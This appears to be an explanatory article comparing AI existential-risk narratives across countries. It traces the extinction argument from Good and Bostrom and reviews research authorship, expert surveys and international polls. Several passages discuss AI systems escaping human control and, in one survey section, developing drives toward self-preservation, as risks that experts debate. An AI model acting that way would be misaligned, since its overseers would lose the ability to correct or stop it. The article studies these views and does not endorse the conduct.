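# Is AI risk discourse Western-centric? Existential-risk narratives compared across countries and cultures

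## What it means to call AI risk discourse Western-centric

AI risk discourse is the public and scholarly argument about the harm that artificial intelligence does or may do. Part of it concerns the worst case, in which AI systems kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Scientists and company heads, many of them in the United States and Britain, have been warning governments and the public of this danger since 2023. Critics in China, India, Africa, Latin America and the West reply that this fear is Western but is presented as though all of humanity shared it.

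The charge that AI risk discourse is Western-centric is often made loosely. Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, reviewed 150 studies and concluded that Western viewpoints dominate the literature on attitudes to AI. But the review covered only English-language studies, so it left out work published in other languages. The Western worries it lists also include jobs, privacy and biased algorithms, so its conclusion about Western dominance is not specific to existential risk.

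### Terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The term comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Existential risks affect all of humanity and allow no recovery. A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, because the survivors could rebuild. The definition does not specify how probable the loss must be.

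*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Official wordings vary a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review of the research, uses the term only if regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases where people passively cede control without any AI system working to take it.

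Existential risk and loss of control overlap, but they are not the same. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows that people who permanently lost control of AI might live on in a diminished state. Conversely, a terrorist could cause extinction with a pathogen designed by a perfectly obedient AI system. The difference matters when comparing countries because a government can take loss of control seriously without ever mentioning extinction.

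*Present-day harms* are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud, disinformation and job loss.

*Framing* is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, which affects what the problem and its remedy appear to be. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared manifesto-style texts from three camps: people who warn of existential catastrophe, "accelerationists" who want AI development unrestrained, and critical scholars who put present-day harms first. They concluded that each camp builds its own assumptions about risk into its story, and that such stories can narrow the range of policies a government considers. Someone who frames AI as a possible cause of extinction will tend to favor limits on the most powerful systems, while someone who frames it as a source of inequality will look to discrimination or labor law, perhaps for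 the same product.

*Salience* is how prominent a concern is relative to others, as distinct from whether people accept it when asked. For example, analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) judged that wider adoption of AI, and managing the consequences, was a more immediate concern for India than an existential threat, since the country is not yet building the most advanced systems. An Indian official could agree with this and still tell a pollster that AI might end humanity.

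### How extinction became a public subject

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society destroys its machines because it fears they will come to dominate it. Alan Turing cited the book the one time he wrote about machines taking control, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*.

The British mathematician I. J. Good turned the fear into an argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and that this "explosion" might end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which contains the best-known form of the argument, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It later calls the machine the last invention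 people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo noted that people who quote the passage often leave that condition out.

Bostrom's 2002 paper listed AI among the ways humanity could die out suddenly, in rough order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In Bostrom's example, people tell a machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study such risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. In California, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focused on the risk from AI.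 Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, appeared in an Oxford volume that Bostrom co-edited. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later Singularity Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

A much wider public met the idea on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The signatories included the prize-winning AI scientists Geoffrey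 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The only evidence the release cites of public support for making this risk a global priority is a poll of Americans.

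The argument flared up again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts the episode from a sceptic's side. Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

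### Four readings of the claim

*Western-centric by origin* means that writers and institutions in Western countries did most of the original work on the ideas. Publication dates and citations can confirm this. Earlier or independent versions of the argument, by people elsewhere who had not read Good or Bostrom, would refute it. The history above largely confirms the claim for the extinction argument, but it rests on English sources and could easily have missed a rival version. Chinese vocabulary also supports the claim. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found that the usual Chinese term, *shengcun fengxian*, occurs mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research. Worry about survival is separate from the imported term, however, and Gittings also quotes a 2023 paper in which China's State Council asks whether human civilization can survive the crises it faces.

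*Western-centric by participation* means that people, money and institutions from Western countries dominate the research and the forums. This can be measured by counting authors, funders, signatories and seats at meetings, and comparing the Western shares with those in AI research as a whole. If the shares turned out no higher in work on AI risk, the criticism would apply to the entire field rather than to the extinction worry in particular. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) describes the African contribution as limited. People who fully accept the danger can also make this criticism. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) takes the risk of a global AI catastrophe seriously, but objects to the assumption that countries of the Global South can play only a marginal part in preventing it, citing India and Singapore as counterexamples.

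AI risk discourse is *Western-centric by content* if the feared outcomes or the reasoning rest on assumptions or interests peculiar to the West. To show this, a critic has to find a premise that the argument needs and that people elsewhere have reason to reject. A defender can refute the charge by restating the argument without that premise, or by pointing to people who reach the same conclusion from another tradition. Good's argument assumes that machines can improve on their own design and that people fail to give them the right aims. Neither premise is about any region or culture. Bostrom's definition is more open to the charge. One of his four classes of existential disaster, the "crunch", is a future in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity". Anyone who doesn't think it would be tragic for people to stay human can reject that class and still fear extinction.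 The definition may therefore be Western-centric in counting the crunch as a disaster, but not in counting extinction as one.

The interests that AI risk discourse serves are harder to attribute to a region. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the British writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. If so, the story serves that industry rather than the West as a whole.

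*Western-centric by uptake* means that the concern is widely held in Western countries and little held elsewhere. The natural test is to ask comparable samples in many countries the same question. A large gap confirms the reading only if it is bigger than response style could produce. Response style means national habits in answering survey scales, such as agreeing readily or avoiding extremes. Similar levels of worry would refute the reading. Acceptance and salience need separate tests, since worry might be equally common in two countries but a leading issue in only one. Uptake by institutions also needs to be distinguished from uptake by the public. The Singapore Consensus is good evidence that loss of control has become a working concept in an Asian capital, but it is weak evidence of what Singaporeans think.

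Global warming shows that an idea can come from the West and find more acceptance elsewhere. The theory is European in origin; Svante Arrhenius calculated in Stockholm in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet. In September 2025, as Gittings recalls, Xi Jinping promised the United Nations General Assembly that China would cut its emissions by 7 to 10 percent by 2035. The day before, Donald Trump had told the same Assembly that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". Among heads of state, the idea had more support in Beijing than in Washington. An idea can also be accepted in only one place and still be true everywhere. In the early 1980s, hardly anyone outside a hospital in Perth, Australia, believed that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers, though it was causing them on every continent.

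### Origin and truth

A Western origin does not show that the worry about AI is false, since a belief held in only one place can still be true. For example, Bostrom's paper describes how some of the people building the first atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Only a few physicists on one secret American project knew of this fear, but if it had been correct, people everywhere would have died, including those who had never heard of the United States. It was incorrect for reasons of physics. Whether AI systems could escape control likewise depends on the machines and the people who run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and better experiments will do more to settle the question than studying who holds which view.

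In the critics' favor, where an idea comes from can affect how much weight agreement about it deserves. Yudkowsky built on Good's work and published under Bostrom's editorship, so agreement among the three does not count as three independent findings. If a small circle also attracts mainly people who are already inclined to worry, their consensus is weaker evidence than its size suggests. This is a reason to discount the consensus and examine the arguments directly, but it does not support the opposite view.

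The discourse's origin tells us more about what its first writers left out. Bostrom classes genocide as a "local" risk, giving the annihilation of several Indian nations as an example. He also excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan from existential risks, because humanity as a whole would recover. Both classifications follow from his definition. But a research program that ranks dangers this way will have little to offer people whose society could be destroyed while humanity survives, and they might reasonably have drawn the categories differently. The same weakness can affect practical risk assessment. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) collects criticism that assessors rely on the judgment of researchers and developers, with a strong focus on the Global North, and so may miss risks that arise elsewhere. A contributor to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January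 2021)* (2021) went further, arguing that some "unintended consequences" of AI are risks that institutions fail to see because they know too little about the people they mean to help.

If AI risk discourse has overlooked a risk, that is a reason to add it to the risks already discussed. People can disagree about priorities, such as whether the added risks should take money and attention away from extinction, without denying that AI could cause extinction.

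### "The West" as a unit

All four readings depend on a line between "the West" and "the rest", but journalists draw it in different places. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that doomsday warnings strike many in China as "distinctly Western". *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026), published the same day, reports that China regards fear of losing control as a purely American problem. If the worry is American, France and Germany belong on the other side of the line. Their law also differs from America's. The European Union has a general AI Act, with a code of practice under which developers of the most capable models must assess the risk of loss of control. In the United States, California has passed its own law, and two senators have introduced a federal bill.

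Opinion varies at least as much within a country as between countries. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gathers three American results for the exact sentence of the 2023 statement. Agreement was 70 percent in a July 2023 poll of 1,001 voters, about 40 percent among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93 percent among 89 people surveyed before a Harvard talk on AI extinction in March 2026. The samples differ in size, date and method, and the last group had chosen to attend the talk. Still, if the thirty-point gap between voters and students had appeared between two countries, readers might well attribute it to culture.

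Commentators divide in the same way. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in an American magazine, argues that doom talk distracts from existing harms, an objection often presented as a view from the Global South. Indian columnists took opposite sides that same month. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) warned in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic, while Prasannarajan treated the warnings as alarmism in *Alarmist Intelligence*.

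"Western" also combines several traits. The United States is rich, English-speaking and historically Christian, and it is home to companies building the most advanced AI. Any of these traits might explain a gap between American and Indian views of AI risk. Comparisons that include countries with only some of them, such as Japan or France, are therefore more informative than a two-way split between regions.

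There are several kinds of evidence on these questions, and few of them bear on more than two readings of "Western-centric". One kind is content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories by fixed rules, by hand or by machine, and count the texts in each category.

| Kind of evidence | Readings it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publication histories and citation trails | Origin | Whether the idea is true, and who holds it now |
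| Counts of authors, funders and signatories | Participation | What those people believe |
| Close reading of arguments and national debates | Content; origin in part | How many people share the view |
| Opinion polls | Uptake among the public | Why countries differ; salience, unless the poll asks about it |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Uptake among experts | What the wider public thinks |
| Content analysis of news | Uptake, as salience in the media | Whether readers agree |
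| Content analysis of policy documents | Uptake by governments and companies | Whether they act on what they publish |
| Psychological experiments | Content; causes of differences in uptake | Whether the effect is large enough to matter outside the laboratory |
| Policy outcomes | Uptake by governments, in practice | Whether framing or something else drove the decision |

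## Who works on AI risk, and what researchers in different regions believe

### Authors and institutions

The broadest count of AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. According to its *ai safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, 21 percent of articles had at least one author at an American institution and 12 percent had one at a Chinese institution. Germany came next with 5 percent, then Britain and India with 4 percent each. No African or Latin American country made the top ten. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, the American share was 30 percent and the Chinese share 16 percent, while India's fell to 2 percent. Over the period, output grew by 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India, both from a lower base than the United States, where it grew by 66 percent. Tsinghua University in Beijing has more of the most-cited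 articles than any other institution.

ETO's *Documentation* explains that the count covers only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. This rule probably lowers China's count more than any other country's. The count also misses unpublished military and company research. ETO assigns each article to the country of the institution named on it, so an article by a Kenyan working at Stanford counts as American. Some articles name no institution, which lowers every country's share.

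The apparent fall in the American share may be an artifact. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the share at 30 percent of about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500. The newer page lists only 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024. American output was growing, so the number should have risen. A change in ETO's data or classification probably explains most of the gap.

Compared with AI research as a whole, Americans are somewhat over-represented in safety research, Chinese authors are heavily under-represented and Europeans are slightly under-represented, so "Western" describes the pattern poorly. In the 2018–2023 data, 44 percent of the most-cited safety articles had American authors, 18 percent had Chinese authors and 17 percent had European ones. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives 36, 31 and 19 percent for AI research as a whole.

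ETO's category is also broader than the study of extinction. ETO trained a machine-learning model to capture anything "in the ballpark" of AI safety and security, and warns of false positives. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences and found two largely separate communities, one working on highly capable systems, deceptive behavior and existential risk, and the other on present harms and social bias. ETO's category probably includes work from both, so the American share of research on extinction alone could be higher or lower than 21 percent.

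Research on present-day harms also seems to be geographically concentrated, which suggests that worry about extinction is not what makes the field Western. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that 48.7 percent of papers on AI bias (337 papers) had a first author in the United States, compared with 51 papers for China and 47 for Britain. South Asia, Africa and Latin America were substantially under-represented. These percentages are not directly comparable with ETO's, which were not based on counting first authors. Still, American researchers dominate both literatures, so shifting attention from extinction to bias would not avoid that dominance.

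### Panels, initiatives and new organizations

Seats on official panels are spread across more countries than authorship is. About thirty governments, together with the European Union, the UN and the OECD, nominated the advisory panel for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. China, India, Indonesia, Brazil, Chile and Mexico each had a nominee, and so did three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. But the panel only advises, while the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, works in Montreal and the British government supplied the secretariat.

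The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has forty members, with no more than two of any one nationality, so Americans can hold at most 5 percent of the seats, however much of the research they do. The rule guarantees a wide range of nationalities, but it also means that the panel's membership doesn't show where expertise or money is concentrated.

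Governments are less evenly involved. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent non-UN initiatives on AI governance, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Seven countries had joined all of them: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Another 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. This result depends on which initiatives were counted. The list excluded UN initiatives such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 of its member states adopted. Most of the seven initiatives also deal with AI in general, so a country's absence from them does not show that it is indifferent to extinction risk.

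Organizations founded outside the West that now work on AI risk include the ILINA Program in Nairobi, AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town, Concordia AI in Beijing, the AI Alignment Network in Tokyo and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. India has the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which works more on fairness and reliability than on extinction. Google announced a $1 million grant to help establish it. Where an organization and its staff are based therefore doesn't show whether they depend on American money.

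Together these counts support the participation reading, except that the United States dominates, rather than the West as a whole. It also dominates research on the harms that critics of extinction talk want to prioritize.

### Two surveys, two pictures

Two large surveys measured what AI researchers believe, which authorship does not show. Their results look hard to reconcile, and people still cite them against each other, although they date from 2023 and 2024, before the current generation of AI systems.

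The older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year. In October 2023, 2,778 people took part, about 15 percent of those contacted, and were paid $50 or the equivalent. Each participant was meant to get a question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, and one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

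| Outcome | Answers | Median probability | Share giving at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of such AI are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In the table, the median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though loss of control is only one of those routes and so cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the more specific wording probably raised the estimates. Wording may have affected the other results in the table too, so readers should be cautious about all of them.

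In the other survey, a team at University College London (UCL) asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "corrective" to talk of long-term, speculative dangers. The team emailed 99,516 researchers with AI papers on a preprint site and obtained 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024, of which 3,718 included an answer to this open question. They sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

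### Why the two questions give different answers

A researcher could believe there is a 5 percent chance that AI will eventually cause extinction and also be certain that AI is spreading false news today. Asked for a single greatest worry, this researcher might well write "misinformation", but would write "5 percent" if asked for the probability of extinction. If every researcher thought this way, the UCL survey would find that nobody put extinction first, AI Impacts would find a median risk of 5 percent, and both results would be accurate. In the terms used here, the open question measures salience, while the probability question comes closer to measuring acceptance.

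The open question also allowed only one answer, so each of the dozens of concerns got a small share. Bias came to 4.5 percent, privacy to 4.0 and inequality to 3.8. The 3.4 percent for extinction doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about it, just as the figure for bias doesn't show that they hardly care about discrimination. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding, answers "Our survey suggests not". This overstates the result, which shows only that few researchers are *most* concerned about extinction.

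The surveys also group risks differently. The AI Impacts questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, while the UCL team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk. If no answer fell into more than one of these three categories, they would total 8.4 percent, just behind misinformation. But other categories can be merged too, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Merging categories narrows the gap between the surveys, but it does not make loss of control the profession's leading worry.

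The surveys also differed in prompting. People answering the open question had to think of extinction themselves, whereas AI Impacts asked them for its probability, which draws an estimate even from someone who has barely considered the matter. Such estimates can be unstable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how the question was put. The much lower figures came when people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. Nobody has shown that AI researchers would shift as much, but their answers varied too widely for the median of 5 percent to represent a consensus. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90 percent of answers to the general extinction question ran from 0 to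 70 percent.

The AI Impacts survey itself provides the best evidence that the surveys are compatible. Its respondents also rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Some 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, and 79 percent did so for the manipulation of public opinion. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked only seventh by the share expressing extreme concern. The survey that produced the extinction figures therefore also found, as UCL did, that misinformation worried researchers more.

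### Objections to the samples

Part of the gap could still come from who answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI researchers have criticized the AI Impacts survey's funding and framing. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two American funders with a strong interest in existential risk, paid for the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for a probability hides the variety of their concerns.

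In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Its strongest evidence comes from the respondents least likely to have joined out of alarm. Among those who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent. Worried volunteers are therefore unlikely to have produced the headline figure, though it could still be a poor forecast.

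AI Impacts criticizes the UCL survey for its low response rate, which it puts at 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 percent, the share of people emailed who began the survey, while about 4 percent ended up in the analysis. By either measure, the great majority of those invited did not take part. The UCL team offered no payment and acknowledges that people interested in such questions may have been more likely to respond.

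### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' P(doom), slang for a person's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with technical terms.

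The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving one, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution. The two groups disagreed mainly about what kind of thing advanced AI will be, and neither view depends on a cultural premise. They also agreed more than these labels suggest. While 43 percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77 percent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

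The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining the concepts better should come first. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most recruited through a fellowship in Cambridge, England. They were far more worried than the other respondents and far more familiar with the terms.

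Field's survey did not compare countries, but its result is relevant to regional differences. One of the terms it tested, "coherent extrapolated volition", was coined by Yudkowsky, and the others also come from a specialist literature written largely in English. Familiarity with these terms therefore partly reflects contact with the circle of writers who developed the extinction argument. If that contact produces concern, researchers without it would worry less wherever they live, and a difference between countries might reflect what researchers have read more than what they value.

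### The newest forecasts

AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its FAQ. The most recent expert figures come from a different project, a standing panel surveyed in repeated waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts for the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

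The answer depended strongly on how fast AI advances. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2 percent. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figure was 10 percent. This threshold is much lower than extinction, so the numbers do not show that experts have become more or less worried since 2023. They suggest that some disagreement about catastrophe comes from disagreement about the pace of progress. Two researchers in different countries could share every assumption about danger and still give different probabilities because one expects slower progress.

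The Institute's summary does not break the experts' answers down by country. Another question was about when a "major government" would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, but only the United States, Britain and the European Union counted as major governments, so an expert who expected the Chinese government to act first could not record that view.

### Differences between regions

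Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had graduated in Asia gave a median probability of 10 percent to extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5 percent among those who had graduated in Europe or North America. This is the opposite of what we would expect if extinction were a Western worry. The Asian graduates also expected machines to outperform humans at every task about eleven years earlier than the others did. According to AI Impacts, a fully representative sample would probably have reported somewhat more risk, because Asian graduates were less likely to take part in the survey.

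The difference is less certain than it appears. On the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the median was 5 percent for both Asian and North American graduates. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10 percent. "Asia" combines China, India, Japan and many other countries whose researchers may disagree with one another. It also refers to where people studied, so it includes graduates of Chinese and Indian universities who now work in California and have been influenced by the debates there.

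O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers working in 92 countries, with 25 percent in the United States, 29 percent in the European Union, 11 percent in Britain and 8 percent in China. This sample could have helped show how views differ by region, but the published analysis compares worries by gender, employer and attitude instead. The team did check whether researchers in Britain differed from the rest on any major issue, and found no substantial differences. Coverage of poorer countries was thin. Of the 714 respondents in low- and middle-income countries, 60 percent worked in China or India, so fewer than 300 people represented 45 other countries. The questionnaire was available only in English.

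In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), however, participants who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread scepticism there about Good's intelligence explosion. One called Chinese companies "very application oriented". This is secondhand testimony from a few people, and the paper describes its international comparisons as speculative. It also doesn't directly contradict the survey, since someone can doubt a sudden explosion and still fear a slower loss of control. Interviewees from Germany and Britain voiced similar doubts, which does more to undermine the idea of a Western consensus, and one contrasted these doubts with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset".

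Kauk asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question, and those from Chinese developers gave slightly higher risk estimates than those from American developers. This is weak evidence about Chinese opinion, because the prompt was in English and the models probably reproduce their training data, including the surveys themselves.

Among researchers who publish at leading international venues, those educated in Asia rate the danger at least as high as their Western-educated colleagues do, which doesn't support the uptake reading. That reading remains untested for researchers who publish mainly in Chinese and for most other regions. When AI Impacts asked about the arrival of human-level AI, only 72 of the roughly 1,600 people whose background it could identify had studied outside Asia, Europe and North America, so any consensus among African or Latin American researchers would barely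 have affected the results.

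## Opinion polls: how worried people in different countries are

Polls can help show whether fear of AI is Western-centric in uptake, meaning common in Western countries and rare elsewhere. Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries about AI, but nearly all their questions measure general unease, such as whether AI makes people feel concerned or excited. Someone can be uneasy about AI because of jobs, faked videos or the pace of change without believing it could cause extinction or escape human control. Commentators nevertheless cite these polls as evidence about existential risk. Only a few polls have asked about extinction or loss of control.

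### General unease

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the best-documented international poll, run by the Pew Research Center in Washington. Between January and April 2025, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, by telephone in thirteen, face to face in ten and through a panel in Australia. In June it surveyed 5,023 Americans, nearly all online. Respondents said whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentages for about half of the countries. Its last column comes from a separate question about awareness.

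| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Argentina | 39 | 41 | 13 | 6 | 28 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 2 | 8 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 10 | 49 |
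| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 | 11 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 35 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 21 |

Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, but Brazil was only two points behind. Argentina matched Britain, and Kenya matched Sweden. Germans were less concerned than Mexicans (35 percent) or Indonesians (32 percent).

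Even so, Western countries were somewhat more concerned on average. The unweighted average is 40 percent across the United States, Canada, Australia and the ten European countries, and 29 percent across the other twelve. But the Western countries range from 29 to 50 percent, a spread about twice as wide as the gap between the two averages. The gap also depends on whether Latin America counts as Western. If Brazil, Argentina and Mexico are included, the Western average stays at 40 percent and the non-Western average falls to 25 percent.

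Income might explain this tendency better than culture, though it doesn't fit the 2025 results cleanly either. Pew's newer poll of 37 countries found concern "especially widespread in high-income countries", according to Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). Richer countries were also more pessimistic about jobs, according to Southern's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (2026). The United States was the third most pessimistic country, with 71 percent of Americans expecting fewer jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). In the 2025 results, however, Japan, South Korea and Israel were among the least concerned countries despite being rich, while Brazil, which is much poorer, was among the most concerned.

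Trust in government could explain some of the exceptions. Poushter and colleagues also asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Only 22 percent of Greeks, 36 percent of Brazilians and 37 percent of Italians did, compared with 89 percent of Indians. But Australians and Canadians were among the most concerned even though about two-thirds of them trusted their country to regulate AI.

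In Gallup's results, worry about AI looks more like a Western pattern. Gallup and Microsoft polled 37 countries for a study published in September 2026, and positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). Gallup's own account, Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026), reports "high levels of worry" in Western countries. In an interview for Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026), Diego-Rosell listed the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta as near the top for worry, and said that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon".

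This goes further than the data support. Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results from Germany or France, and in Pew's poll both countries were less concerned than Britain. The three countries where negative feelings outweighed positive ones were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell suggested that stress may affect people's answers about AI when they live with a lot of it, which could explain the results in Egypt and Palestine but might also apply to some Western results.

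Western countries also differ among themselves. In August 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed nine of them and found more pessimism about AI in the English-speaking countries than in the others. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 31 to 36 percent expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, and 25 to 28 percent expected the reverse. In Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 14 to 27 percent expected more drawbacks than benefits, and in Spain 49 percent expected more benefits than drawbacks.

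A country's position can change with the question. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and published the results in June 2026. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, Americans and Canadians were the most negative when asked whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Brazil was therefore one of the most optimistic countries in this poll, though it had been one of the most concerned in a poll a year earlier. Brazilians may expect AI to improve society and still feel uneasy about its growing use in their daily lives. The polls also differed in sample and date, so wording may not explain the whole contrast.

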